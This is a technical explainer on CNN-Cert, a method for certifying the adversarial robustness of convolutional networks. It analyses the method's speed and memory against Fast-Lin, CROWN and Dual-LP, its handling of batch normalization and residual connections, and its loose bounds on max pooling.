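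In the four-layer MNIST network, for example, each output of the third convolution has 45 coefficients on the second convolution. Carrying them back one more layer multiplies each by 45 weights, so each output takes 2,025 multiplications and all 2,420 outputs take 4.9 million. The sparse product also takes 4.9 million, while the dense product takes 2,420 · 2,880 · 3,380, or about 23.6 billion, nearly all of which are multiplications by zero.

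The two efficient methods still track positions differently. Sparse-matrix software has to read the column numbers and merge the products that land in the same column. CNN-Cert computes each position from the filter's indices, so it stores no column numbers.

CNN-Cert does about twice as many multiplications as sparse Fast-Lin because its adaptive bounds use two coefficient tensors, while Fast-Lin's parallel lines use one.

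### How the methods were timed

Boopathy and colleagues wrote CNN-Cert in Python with numpy, an array library, and numba, which compiles Python loops to machine code. They ran the experiments on an AMD server processor but do not report how many cores each method could use. Most averages cover only 10 random test images, each with a random target class, because some competing methods were slow.

They compared CNN-Cert with four other implementations:

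- Fast-Lin on the unrolled network, with dense matrices.
- Fast-Lin with sparse matrices, which they wrote themselves for this comparison.
- CROWN on the unrolled network.
- Dual-LP, which solves the dual of a linear program for each bound. They describe its result as the best that the dual approach of Dvijotham and colleagues could reach.

The times are noisy. For the same four-layer network, with adaptive bounds in the l-infinity norm, CNN-Cert's average time over 10 images is 2.33, 1.66 or 1.27 seconds, depending on the table in the paper. A single speed-up could therefore be off by a factor of almost two, even without counting any differences between networks.

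### Where 17, 11 and 366 come from

The abstract claims speed-ups of up to 17 times over Fast-Lin, 11 times over CROWN and 366 times over Dual-LP. Each figure comes from a different MNIST network, all with five filters per layer:

| Compared with | Network | Norm | CNN-Cert | Other method | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense Fast-Lin | 3 layers | l1 | 0.26 s | 4.43 s | 17.2 |
| CROWN | 8 layers | l-infinity | 18.27 s | 208.21 s | 11.4 |
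| Dual-LP | 4 layers | l-infinity | 2.33 s | 853.20 s | 366.1 |

The 17.2-fold speed-up is close to the 15.8 and 15.9 for the same network in the other two norms. With eight layers, the speed-up over dense Fast-Lin is 3.4 in the l-infinity and l2 norms. It is 8.8 in the l1 norm, but only because the dense method took 112 seconds there instead of about 47, which looks like a disturbance in the measurement.

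In the composition counted above, the dense method does about 4,800 times as many multiplications as CNN-Cert, but CNN-Cert certified that four-layer network only 4 to 10 times as fast. This is probably because processors and numerical libraries compute large dense matrix products very efficiently. Assuming 15 search steps per image, dense Fast-Lin did about 60 billion multiplications per second on this network, while CNN-Cert did fewer than half a billion.

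CNN-Cert's 11.4-fold speed-up over CROWN comes from a network with adaptive ReLU bounds. The speed-up is the same in the l2 norm and 6.8-fold in the l1 norm. On eight-layer networks with sigmoid, tanh or arctan activations, CNN-Cert was 9 to 11 times as fast as CROWN, although it used more accurate bounding lines there.

CNN-Cert was only 2.5 times faster than CROWN in the l-infinity norm when CROWN used Fast-Lin's parallel lines. The CROWN times in that case match the Fast-Lin times listed elsewhere to the hundredth of a second in all three norms. They are probably from the same runs, since the two methods coincide when they use the same lines. Boopathy and colleagues did not test a sparse version of CROWN, so the 11.4-fold speedup mostly reflects the time taken by dense unrolling.

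The 366-fold speed-up is over Dual-LP, which has to solve optimization problems. CNN-Cert evaluates a closed formula, so the gap would be large even on a fully connected network and doesn't measure the time saved by not unrolling. Boopathy and colleagues say their Dual-LP code requires Gurobi, a general-purpose commercial solver. They ran it on only one of the convolutional networks and marked it as computationally infeasible on the others. In the l2 and l1 norms, Dual-LP took about 230 seconds instead of 853, and the speed-ups were 270 and 265.

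A specialized solver could have done better. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* reports better bounds in a tenth of the time of off-the-shelf solvers, using dual methods that exploit convolutions and run on a GPU. It solves a different linear program, so the tenfold speedup does not apply directly here, but it shows that a general-purpose solver is a slow baseline.

### Sparse Fast-Lin overtakes CNN-Cert

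In the main text, Boopathy and colleagues conclude that CNN-Cert is also faster than sparse Fast-Lin. That holds for all five networks in the main comparison, where CNN-Cert is 1.4 to 5.2 times as fast. The appendix has a wider range of networks and a different result. These are some of its l-infinity times, including one network for CIFAR-10, a test set of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels:

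| Network | CNN-Cert | Speed-up over dense Fast-Lin | Speed-up over sparse Fast-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers, 5 filters | 0.06 s | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| MNIST, 3 layers, 5 filters | 0.25 s | 15.9 | 9.4 |
| MNIST, 6 layers, 5 filters | 4.71 s | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| MNIST, 8 layers, 5 filters | 13.67 s | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| MNIST, 8 layers, 10 filters | 61.74 s | not given | 0.9 |
| MNIST, 8 layers, 20 filters | 422.15 s | not given | 0.6 |
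| CIFAR-10, 7 layers, 20 filters | 432.05 s | not given | 0.7 |

A speed-up below 1 means that CNN-Cert is slower. On the eight-layer MNIST network with 20 filters, CNN-Cert took 422 seconds per image, and its speed-up of 0.6 implies that sparse Fast-Lin took about 250. The speed-up is 0.6 in all three norms on this network and 0.7 in all three on the CIFAR-10 network, so a disturbance in one run does not explain the slower times.

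Depth affects CNN-Cert's running time more than the number of neurons does. CNN-Cert certified a five-layer CIFAR-10 network with 20 filters and 58,720 hidden neurons in 99 seconds, slightly faster than sparse Fast-Lin. The eight-layer MNIST network has about as many hidden neurons (58,240) but took more than four times as long to certify.

Boopathy and colleagues note in the main text that the runtime advantage shrinks with network size, but do not explain why. The growing patches can explain this for the dense comparison, because fewer of the dense method's multiplications are by zero in a deeper network. The patches cannot explain the reversal against sparse Fast-Lin, because they grow equally for both methods.

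The multiplication counts also suggest an explanation for the reversal, though this is an inference because the paper does not break down the running times. On the two-layer network, one pass takes only about 300,000 multiplications, yet sparse Fast-Lin took roughly 1.5 seconds, twice as long as dense Fast-Lin. Most of that time must have gone into setting up and handling the sparse matrices, so the 25-fold speed-up on this network largely reflects that overhead.

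In larger networks, multiplications take up more of the running time, and CNN-Cert does about twice as many. If both programs multiplied at the same speed and did nothing else, the ratio would be 0.5, close to the measured 0.6. CNN-Cert also took about the same time with parallel lines as with adaptive ones (18.34 and 18.27 seconds on the eight-layer network with five filters). This suggests that the program computes two coefficient tensors even when one would be enough.

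Two other differences may contribute. Fast-Lin may take fewer search steps than CNN-Cert. Sparse-matrix software can drop the coefficients of inactive ReLUs, which are zero, while CNN-Cert's fixed patches still store them.

The two methods also use different relaxations. CNN-Cert's adaptive bounds took longer but certified larger radii on these networks than Fast-Lin's parallel lines did. Isolating the convolutional form's effect on speed would require timing it against sparse matrices with the same bounding lines and the same number of search steps.

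### Memory

The paper doesn't report memory use, but we can count the stored entries. At distance d, one layer's outputs have about r²d²k²n² coefficients, compared with r⁴n² after dense unrolling, so the memory savings also shrink with depth.

In the eight-layer MNIST network with 20 filters, the seventh convolution has 3,920 outputs. For each bound, every output has 3,380 coefficients on the first convolution, or 13.2 million in total. At four bytes per number, the upper and lower coefficients together take up about 106 megabytes. A dense matrix in place of either coefficient tensor would have 53 million entries, four times as many.

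Storing the weights as filters saves much more memory. The seven convolutions have fewer than 22,000 filter weights in total, but writing them as dense matrices takes about 460 million entries, or 1.8 gigabytes. Sparse matrices also avoid most of this storage, but they still keep a separate copy of the filter's weights for every position, along with a column number for each entry. A sparse matrix of coefficients holds about as many values as the corresponding CNN-Cert tensor, and the column numbers roughly double the space.

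The program can discard the old coefficient tensors once it has carried the coefficients back one layer, so peak memory depends on the size of the largest tensor rather than the total size of all of them.

That peak becomes a problem for larger images. A layer with 224 by 224 positions and 64 channels, a common size in photograph classifiers, has 3.2 million outputs. One layer back, where the patch is 3 by 3, a single tensor has about 1.85 billion coefficients and takes up 7.4 gigabytes. Two layers back, it takes up more than 20 gigabytes. A program can process the outputs in batches to fit the coefficients into memory, but the number of multiplications stays the same.

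### Is it as cheap as running the network?

The CNN-Cert paper claims that its method has "a similar cost to forward-propagation", which is running the network once on an image. This is correct about how the computation grows with image size. A forward pass takes about r²mk²n² multiplications, so the computation for both CNN-Cert and a forward pass is proportional to r² as long as the patches remain smaller than the layers. Doubling the image's width multiplies both by 4, but it multiplies the computation for dense unrolling by 64.

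Once the intermediate bounds are known, computing the upper and lower bounds on one class score takes about as much work as two forward passes, one for each bound. If the output's coefficients cover a whole layer, carrying them back through a convolution takes as many multiplications as running that convolution forward.

A complete certificate takes far more computation, because the algorithm computes intermediate bounds for every neuron and recomputes them at each step of the search. For the eight-layer MNIST network with 20 filters, a forward pass takes about 8.2 million multiplications. One pass of CNN-Cert takes about 10.8 billion for the upper bounds and as many for the lower bounds, and the search repeats this 15 times. The total is around 320 billion multiplications, equivalent to about 40,000 forward passes.

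The paper compares CNN-Cert with forward propagation to introduce a contrast with exact solvers such as Reluplex, whose running time can grow exponentially. Any polynomial running time is a large improvement on that, but it can still be long in practice. On a seven-layer network for Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs, CNN-Cert took about 5,500 seconds, or an hour and a half, per image.

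## How are batch normalization and residual connections bounded?

CNN-Cert handles batch normalization and residual connections exactly. After training, batch normalization multiplies each value by one constant and adds another, and a residual connection adds a block's input to its output. Both operations are linear, so they change the coefficients in backward substitution but need no relaxation. The error in the bound comes from the activations, although both operations can affect its size.

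### Batch normalization as a scale and a shift

Batch normalization rescales a layer's outputs, one channel at a time, to keep their mean and variance stable. During training, the mean and variance come from the current batch of images. At test time, the layer uses running averages saved from training, so its output for one image no longer depends on any other image:

z = γ(y − μ)/√(σ² + ε₀) + β.

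Here μ and σ² are the saved mean and variance, γ and β are numbers that the network learned, and ε₀ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With s = γ/√(σ² + ε₀), this becomes

z = s · y + (β − s · μ).

Boopathy and colleagues therefore use s as the coefficient and β − s · μ as the constant in both the upper and lower bounds.

The layer can also be folded into the convolution before it. If that convolution has filter W and bias b, the two layers are equivalent to a single convolution with filter sW and bias s(b − μ) + β. For example, a filter (1, −1) without a bias, followed by a normalization with s = 2, μ = 0.5 and β = 0, becomes the filter (2, −2) with a bias of −1. The folded network computes the same function, so CNN-Cert should certify the same radius for it, apart from rounding.

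Batch normalization can also be folded into the convolution after it, but padding complicates this. The padding zeros are added after the normalization, so the shift isn't applied to them, and outputs near the border need a different constant from those in the middle.

If the learned γ is negative, s is negative too, and the lower end of the input range gives the upper end of the output range. With s = −2 and no shift, for example, a range of −1 to 3 becomes −6 to 2. Backward substitution needs no special rule for this because multiplying a coefficient by a negative s flips the coefficient's sign, and the algorithm then uses the other line at the ReLU.

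None of this holds during training, when the mean and variance change with the batch. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* notes that its bounds therefore do not formally cover batch normalization, and suggests treating the scale and shift as ordinary parameters, as at test time.

### A smaller radius with batch normalization

Boopathy and colleagues certified two versions of the four-layer MNIST network with five filters per layer, one with batch normalization and one without. These are the average radii with adaptive ReLU bounds and the average distortions at which an attack succeeded:

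| Norm | Radius, with | Radius, without | Attack, with | Attack, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 0.0105 | 0.0492 | 0.0785 | 0.1488 |
| l2 | 0.0333 | 0.1794 | 0.8678 | 3.1407 |
| l1 | 0.0604 | 0.3363 | 6.1088 | 14.4516 |

The l-infinity radius is 4.7 times smaller with batch normalization. CNN-Cert treats the batch normalization layer exactly, so approximation of that layer cannot explain the difference. The two networks were trained separately and have different weights in every layer.

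Part of the difference may arise from the normalized network being more fragile, since the attack also needed only about half as much l-infinity distortion on it. But the certified radius also fell from 33% of the attack's distortion to 13%, so the relaxations are probably looser in the normalized network too.

A positive scale cannot loosen the bounds by itself. ReLU(s · y) equals s · ReLU(y), so both bounding lines are scaled by the same factor, which the next layer's weights can undo. The shift can affect the bounds because it can move a neuron's input range across zero. A neuron with a range of 1 to 3 needs no relaxation, but a shift of −2 changes the range to −1 to 1, which requires one. Counting such neurons in the two networks would test this explanation, but the paper gives no counts.

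In the same table, the product of weight norms, usually the weakest certificate, gives the normalized network an l2 radius of 0.3023. That is nine times CNN-Cert's radius and larger than the 0.1794 certified for the network without batch normalization. If the figure is valid, the normalized network has the larger l2 certificate. However, the calculation may have left out the normalization scales, in which case the figure would not be a valid certificate. Boopathy and colleagues do not comment on it.

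Boopathy and colleagues present the smaller radii as a possible insight into how architecture affects certified robustness, and suggest using CNN-Cert to search for more robust networks. One pair of networks, tested on ten images, is weak support for a general rule. They do not report test accuracy for either network in the paper, and they write in the notes to their code that the models were "not particularly optimized" for it.

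### Batch normalization in certified training

Later evidence comes from networks trained to be certifiable. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) explains that certified training computes bounds on the differences between class scores, puts them into the ordinary loss function and adjusts the weights to reduce the result. Training thus minimizes an upper bound on the network's worst-case loss. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, computes the bounds with interval arithmetic.

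Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, trained a seven-layer convolutional network this way on CIFAR-10, for l-infinity perturbations of 8/255 (about 0.031). They varied only where the network had batch normalization. The verified error is the share of test images for which the method cannot prove a correct prediction at that size:

| Batch normalization | Verified error, 70 epochs | Verified error, 160 epochs | Ordinary error, 160 epochs |
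|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.18% | 69.43% | 57.08% |
| After convolutions only | 71.12% | 69.21% | 57.21% |
| Also after the hidden fully connected layer | 69.88% | 67.01% | 53.80% |

Each figure is an average of five runs. At 160 epochs, the verified errors vary by about 0.3 percentage points between runs, much less than the 2.4-point improvement from full normalization. Normalizing only the convolutions made no clear difference in the long runs and worsened results in the short ones.

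Shi and colleagues attribute the gain to batch normalization keeping more neurons in use. Interval training tends to turn ReLUs off, because a ReLU that is always off outputs exactly zero and so its interval has no width. If too many neurons are off, the network can no longer classify well. Batch normalization counters this by moving the centres of the intervals back towards zero before it applies its learned scale and shift.

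Centring ranges on zero also increases the number of neurons that need a relaxation. In an ordinarily trained network like the one in the CNN-Cert experiments, this could loosen the certificate without any benefit. Under certified training, the weights can adjust because the loss penalizes loose bounds. The two results are compatible, and neither shows that batch normalization has a fixed effect on robustness.

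### Adding the identity

A residual block computes a change to its input and adds the input back. With input x, it computes

y = W₁ ∗ x + b₁

z = W₂ ∗ ReLU(y) + b₂ + x.

The two convolutions and the ReLU between them form the branch, and the last term is the skip path. z is the value of the sum, before the additional ReLU that many networks apply.

For an upper bound on z, the activation and the second convolution form the same block as before, with coefficient tensor A_act and constant B_act:

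z ≤ A_act ∗ y + B_act + x.

Substituting the first convolution for y gives

z ≤ (A_act ∗ W₁ + I) ∗ x + A_act ∗ b₁ + B_act.

So the coefficient tensor of the whole block is

A_res = A_act ∗ W₁ + I.

The tensor I has a 1 for the input at the same position and channel as the output, and zeros elsewhere. The lower bound has the same form but uses the lower-bound versions of A_act and B_act. If both convolutions have 3 by 3 filters and a padding of 1, A_act ∗ W₁ covers a 5 by 5 patch, and I adds 1 to the middle coefficient in the output's own channel. The skip path therefore does not enlarge the patch and requires one addition per output.

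That addition preserves the dependence between the branch and the skip path. Both contribute coefficients on the same x, so these combine before the algorithm computes the worst perturbation. If the branch contributes a coefficient of −0.8 and the skip path contributes 1, the bound has a coefficient of 0.2.

For example, suppose a residual block takes a single number x between −1 and 1 and computes x − ReLU(x). The result is x when x is negative and 0 otherwise, so its true range is −1 to 0.

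With separate intervals, x lies between −1 and 1 and −ReLU(x) between −1 and 0, and the sum lies between −2 and 1. With linear bounds, the lower end comes from the upper line 0.5(x + 1):

x − ReLU(x) ≥ x − 0.5(x + 1) = 0.5x − 0.5 ≥ −1.

This is already exact. The upper end depends on the slope a of the lower line, because

x − ReLU(x) ≤ x − ax = (1 − a)x,

which is at most 1 − a. The results are:

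| Bound | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | −2 | 1 |
| Linear, a = 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Linear, a = 0.5 (Fast-Lin) | −1 | 0.5 |
| Linear, a = 1 (adaptive) | −1 | 0 |
| True range | −1 | 0 |

With a slope of 1, the branch cancels the skip path completely.

### A projection, and a ReLU after the sum

The identity only works if the block's input and output have the same shape. When a block shrinks the grid or changes the number of channels, the skip path usually has a small convolution of its own, called a projection. If its filter is P and its bias is b_P, the same derivation gives

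A_res = A_act ∗ W₁ + P

and adds b_P to the constant. A projection is linear, and so is any batch normalization on the skip path, so the skip path still adds no error.

The coefficients of the branch and the shortcut must be matched by input position before they are added. Suppose the branch has two convolutions with 3 by 3 filters and padding 1, the first with stride 2 and the second with stride 1. Each output of the branch then depends on a 7 by 7 patch of the block's input. A 1 by 1 projection with stride 2 uses only the center of that patch, so its coefficients are added there.

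In a deeper network, the backward pass reaches the residual block with coefficients C on the block's output z. The skip path passes C on unchanged, or as C ∗ P if there is a projection. The branch carries C back through the second convolution, the ReLU's bounding lines and the first convolution. The algorithm then adds the two resulting arrays, so it has to keep the skip path's coefficients in memory until it finishes the branch.

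A ReLU after the sum gets the usual relaxation, with l and u taken from the combined bound on z. In the small example, the exact range of z is −1 to 0, so such a ReLU is always off and outputs exactly 0. With Fast-Lin's slope, the upper end of the range is 0.5, so the ReLU would need a relaxation and the bounds would allow an output of up to 0.5. Separate intervals would allow an output of up to 1.

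The output of this ReLU, v = ReLU(z), enters the next block through both the skip path and the branch. The algorithm should add the coefficients from both paths before it chooses a line. Suppose z ranges from −1 to 1 and v has a coefficient of 1 from the skip path and −0.8 from the branch. The total is 0.2, and the upper line gives a bound of 0.2 · 0.5(z + 1), which is at most 0.2, the true maximum. If the algorithm chose a line for each path separately, using the adaptive lower line for the branch, the bound would be 0.5(z + 1) − 0.8z, which reaches 0.8 at z = −1.

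### Skip connections in reverse

The same rule appears in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, which approaches the problem through duality. In place of the smallest possible score difference, it bounds a second optimization problem whose value can never be larger. It evaluates that problem with a dual network, which runs from the output back to the input. For a residual connection from layer j into layer i, the values ν in the dual network follow

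ν_j = W_jᵀ ν_{j+1} + ν_i.

These values have the same role as CNN-Cert's coefficients, apart from a sign convention. The first term passes back through the branch, with the transposed matrix W_jᵀ in place of a transposed convolution. The second term comes directly from the end of the skip path and corresponds to I. The dual network keeps each skip connection of the original network but reverses its direction.

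The dual framework lets any layer take input from all the layers before it. This makes it more general than a single residual formula, because it also covers dense networks, in which each layer feeds many later ones.

Skip connections complicate the proof because layers that share an input have dependent constraints, which cannot be converted to dual form one by one. The paper instead groups the terms by linking each layer to all the layers that use its output, and proves that the result is still a valid lower bound. Linear operations don't loosen the bound here either.

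For ReLUs, the dual network uses the slope u/(u − l), as Fast-Lin does, so it would give an upper bound of 0.5 on x − ReLU(x). The exact treatment of the skip path was already available, so CNN-Cert adds only a choice of slopes and the convolutional form for residual networks.

*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* used its bounds for certified training of networks, including a CIFAR-10 network with four residual blocks and 107,496 hidden units. For l-infinity perturbations of 2/255, that network had a verified error of 46.11%, compared with 46.59% for a large plain network (one without skip connections). At 8/255, the errors were 78.22% and 83.43% respectively, but a much smaller plain network reached 79.25%. One epoch took 1,685 seconds for the residual network and 466 seconds for the large plain one.

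Shi and colleagues found no advantage for residual networks at 8/255. With full batch normalization and their complete training method, verified errors averaged 65.58% for the plain seven-layer network, 65.91% for a Wide-ResNet and 66.91% for a ResNeXt, another residual design. These networks also differ in width and depth, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the skip connections. Support for such layers has since become routine. For example, auto_LiRPA, a library for linear-relaxation bounds, includes a ResNet-18 and a ResNeXt among its sample CIFAR-10 models.

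### Certified radii of residual networks

Boopathy and colleagues certified MNIST networks with two to five residual blocks, each block with two convolutions. These are the average radii with Fast-Lin's parallel lines and with adaptive ones:

| Network | Norm | Parallel | Adaptive | Change | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-2 | l-infinity | 0.0183 | 0.0197 | +8% | 0.0348 |
| | l2 | 0.0653 | 0.0739 | +13% | 0.2892 |
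| | l1 | 0.1188 | 0.1333 | +12% | 4.8225 |
| ResNet-3 | l-infinity | 0.0179 | 0.0202 | +13% | 0.0423 |
| | l2 | 0.0767 | 0.0809 | +5% | 0.3884 |
| | l1 | 0.1461 | 0.1514 | +4% | 5.9454 |
| ResNet-4 | l-infinity | 0.0153 | 0.0166 | +8% | 0.0676 |
| | l2 | 0.0614 | 0.0683 | +11% | 1.0094 |
| | l1 | 0.1012 | 0.1241 | +23% | 9.1925 |
| ResNet-5 | l-infinity | 0.0061 | 0.0062 | +2% | not given |
| | l2 | 0.0361 | 0.0283 | −22% | not given |
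| | l1 | 0.0756 | 0.0525 | −31% | not given |

The main text covers the first three networks and concludes that CNN-Cert improves on Fast-Lin. But both columns of radii come from CNN-Cert, and no competing verifier ran on these networks. The radii therefore show the effect of the choice of lines, but not how CNN-Cert compares with other ways of certifying a residual network.

With two blocks, the adaptive l-infinity radius is 57% of the distortion at which the attack succeeded, and with four blocks it is 25%. The attack needed a larger distortion on the deeper network, but the certified radius shrank, which suggests that the bound loosens with depth.

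The paper's table also includes CLEVER, which estimates robustness without proving a bound. For ResNet-2, its average l2 estimate is 0.7046, although the attack changed predictions at an average distortion of 0.2892. An estimate can therefore be far above the minimum distortion needed to change a prediction.

The time per image in the l-infinity norm rose from 2.25 seconds with two blocks to 28.18 with four and 63.87 with five. Doubling the blocks from two to four multiplied the time by 12.5, not far from the factor of 16 expected if time grew with the fourth power of depth.

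The derivation of A_res works for any activation function with two bounding lines, and the experiments include three others. These are the l-infinity radii:

| Network | ReLU, adaptive | Sigmoid | Tanh | Arctan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-2 | 0.0197 | 0.0063 | 0.0274 | 0.0130 |
| ResNet-3 | 0.0202 | 0.0042 | 0.0058 | 0.0048 |
| ResNet-4 | 0.0166 | 0.0049 | 0.0082 | 0.0085 |
| ResNet-5 | 0.0062 | 0.0110 | 0.0081 | 0.0075 |

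Tanh has the largest radius with two blocks, ReLU with three and four, and sigmoid with five. Each entry comes from a separately trained network, so the table cannot be used to rank the activation functions.

### How a tighter line can give a smaller radius

On ResNet-5, the adaptive lines reduced the l2 radius by 22% and the l1 radius by 31%. Boopathy and colleagues report these reductions in the appendix but do not explain them. One or two images can heavily affect an average over ten, but a real effect is also plausible. The adaptive line also gave a slightly smaller radius than the parallel one in the two-pixel toy network.

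The block x − ReLU(x) shows a larger loss if its range is slightly different. Let the image have x = −0.1, and let the margin of the predicted class over the target be

0.5 − (x − ReLU(x)).

The margin is always at least 0.5, so no perturbation changes the prediction. If x can move by up to 1, it ranges from −1.1 to 0.9. Now |l| is larger than u, so the adaptive rule sets the lower line's slope to 0. The area between this line and the ReLU is 0.405, compared with 0.495 for Fast-Lin's slope of 0.45.

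The adaptive line is tighter, but it removes the branch from the bound and leaves only the skip path. The upper bound on the block is then x, which can reach 0.9, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.4. With Fast-Lin's parallel line, the upper bound is 0.55x, which is at most 0.495, and the margin stays positive. Repeating the calculation for other perturbation sizes gives a certified radius of 0.6 with the adaptive line and about 1.01 with the parallel one.

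The tightness of the bound for this block depends on how well the lower line cancels the skip path. The adaptive rule chooses the slope using only l and u, but the best slope also depends on the weights of the branch. If the block were x − 2ReLU(x) and x ranged from −1 to 1, Fast-Lin's slope of 0.5 would cancel the skip path and give the exact upper bound of 0. The adaptive slope of 1 would give −x, which can reach 1.

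In a real network, each neuron contributes to many outputs, with a different coefficient for each, so a slope that tightens the bound on one output can loosen the bound on another. The best slope can also differ between norms, but the rule accounts for the norm only through its effect on l and u.

Each set of lines gives a valid proof, so a user can run the algorithm with both and keep the larger radius for each image. On ResNet-5 this would give an average l2 radius of at least 0.0361 and take about twice the computing time.

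## How does CNN-Cert bound max pooling, and why is the bound loose?

CNN-Cert bounds the output of each max-pooling window between two parallel planes, which are linear functions of the window's inputs. The upper plane is loose because it adds contributions from several inputs, although only the largest input determines the output. For four inputs that each range from 0 to 1, the upper plane reaches 1.75, while the output never exceeds 1.

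A max-pooling layer works like average pooling but outputs the largest value in each window instead of the mean. This makes it nonlinear, so CNN-Cert needs a relaxation to bound it.

### Several inputs instead of one

For a ReLU, the chord is the lowest possible linear upper bound over the whole input range. A line has two free parameters, its slope and its intercept, so it can match the ReLU at both end points.

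The inputs of a 2 by 2 pooling window range over a four-dimensional box with 16 corners. The maximum is convex, like the ReLU, so a plane that is at or above it at every corner is at or above it throughout the box. But a plane in four inputs has only five free parameters, four slopes and a constant, so it usually cannot match the maximum at all 16 corners. Lowering the plane at one corner can require raising it at another, so there may be no single best plane.

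This may be why verifiers differ so much in how they treat max pooling. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the maximum has received little attention compared with other nonlinear functions and has no agreed standard relaxation.

### The upper plane

Boopathy and colleagues derive their planes in an appendix. Let the window's inputs be x₁ to xₙ, with intermediate lower and upper bounds l_i and u_i. They first discard every input whose upper bound is no higher than another input's lower bound, since it can never exceed that other input. If only one input remains, the output equals that input and the bound is exact. Otherwise, every remaining lower bound is below every remaining upper bound.

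The upper plane is

U(x) = Σ (u_i − γ)(x_i − l_i)/(u_i − l_i) + γ,

where γ is the plane's value when all inputs are at their lower bounds. If one input then rises to its upper bound, its term adds u_i − γ, so the plane equals u_i. That is also the true maximum at this corner. The plane therefore matches the maximum at n corners, whatever the value of γ.

To choose γ, the algorithm first computes

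γ₀ = (Σ u_i/(u_i − l_i) − 1) / (Σ 1/(u_i − l_i)),

the value at which the slopes (u_i − γ)/(u_i − l_i) add up to 1. It then clips γ₀ to the range between the largest lower bound and the smallest upper bound:

γ = min{max{γ₀, max l_i}, min u_i}.

Clipping γ keeps every slope between 0 and 1. Without clipping, a slope would be negative if γ were above that input's upper bound, and it would exceed 1 if γ were below the input's lower bound.

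For two inputs a and b, the maximum equals b + ReLU(a − b). Replacing this ReLU with its chord gives exactly the plane above, if the range of a − b is computed from the separate ranges of a and b. With three or more inputs, the formula does not reduce to a single chord.

An implementation needs the discarding step, which the main-text table of the CNN-Cert paper omits. Suppose one input, x₁, ranges from 0.5 to 1 and another, x₂, from 0 to 0.2. If the algorithm kept both, the clipping rule would set γ = 0.2 and the plane would be 1.6(x₁ − 0.5) + 0.2. At x₁ = 0.5 the plane equals 0.2, below the true maximum of 0.5, so the certificate would be invalid.

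### Why the upper plane is valid

The proof measures how far each input has moved through its range, as a fraction from 0 to 1, and adds up the fractions:

s = Σ (x_i − l_i)/(u_i − l_i).

If s = 1, the point x is a weighted average of the n corners at which the plane is exact, with the fractions as weights. The plane is linear, so its value at x is the same weighted average of the corner values u_i. The maximum is convex, so its value at x is at most this average.

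If s > 1, we can lower the inputs other than the largest until s = 1, because the largest input contributes at most 1 to the sum. The maximum stays the same, and the plane does not rise because no slope is negative. The plane is now at or above the maximum, so it was also at or above it before the change.

If s < 1, we can raise the largest input by some δ until s = 1. The maximum rises by δ, and the plane rises by at most δ because no slope exceeds 1. The plane is then at or above the maximum, so it must have been at or above it before the increase too.

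The argument requires only that the slopes be between 0 and 1, so it holds for any γ between the largest lower bound and the smallest upper bound. The choice of γ₀ affects only how tight the planes are.

### The lower plane

The lower plane has the same slopes as the upper one. If a_i is the slope for input i and G is the sum of the slopes, it is

L(x) = Σ a_i(x_i − η) + η,

where the constant η depends on G.

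If G = 1, the two terms with η cancel, and L is a weighted average of the inputs. An average cannot exceed the largest input, so the bound is valid.

If G > 1, η is the largest upper bound, so every x_i − η is zero or negative. Replacing each x_i with the maximum M shows that L is at most G(M − η) + η. Since M − η is not positive and G is greater than 1, this expression is at most M.

The appendix also covers G < 1, where η is the smallest lower bound, but this case cannot occur once the algorithm has discarded the irrelevant inputs. G could fall below 1 only if clipping raised γ to the largest lower bound, but the input with that lower bound would then have a slope of exactly 1, and the other slopes would be positive.

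Both planes have the same slopes, like the parallel lines Fast-Lin uses to bound a ReLU. The disadvantage is also similar, because a slope that suits the lower bound may be a poor choice for the upper bound.

### Four inputs from 0 to 1

Pooling windows whose inputs all have the same range are common. On a uniform background, such as the black area around an MNIST digit, a first-layer filter produces the same value at every position, and an l-infinity perturbation can move each of these values by the same amount.

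For four inputs that range from 0 to 1, γ₀ = (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75, and no clipping is necessary. The planes are

U = 0.25(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + 0.75

L = 0.25(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄).

L is the mean of the inputs, and U is 0.75 above it everywhere. A constant upper bound of 1 is also valid, because no input exceeds 1. These are the values at the corners of the box and at its centre:

| Inputs | Number of such points | True maximum | U | Constant bound | L |
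|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| One 1, three 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Two 1, two 0 | 6 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Three 1, one 0 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| All 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 1 | 1 |
| All 0.5 (centre) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.5 |

U is exact only at the four corners where one input is 1 and the rest are 0, while the constant is exact at 15 of the 16 corners. U is lower than the constant only where the inputs sum to less than 1, which is 1/24 of the box's volume.

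Xiao, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation*, describe CNN-Cert's plane as passing through n chosen points and call the resulting bounds loose. They judge an upper plane by its value at the centre of the box. A linear function's average over a box equals its value at the centre, so the upper plane with the lowest centre value also leaves the smallest volume between itself and the maximum function.

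By this measure, U scores 1.25 and the constant scores 1. No valid plane can score below 1, because the centre lies midway between the corners (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1), and the plane must be at least 1 at both. The true maximum averages 0.8 over the box, so U is too high by 0.45 on average and the constant by 0.2.

The constant comes from setting γ = 1 in CNN-Cert's formula, which the proof allows. Choosing γ₀ instead makes the slopes add up to 1 and gives a simple lower plane, but it makes the upper plane less accurate.

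When each of the n inputs ranges from 0 to 1, the upper plane U equals 1.5 − 1/n at the centre and 2 − 1/n where all inputs are 1. With two inputs, U is 1 at the centre, which is the lowest value any upper-bounding plane can have there. With the nine inputs of a 3 by 3 window, U is about 1.39 at the centre and 1.89 where all inputs are 1.

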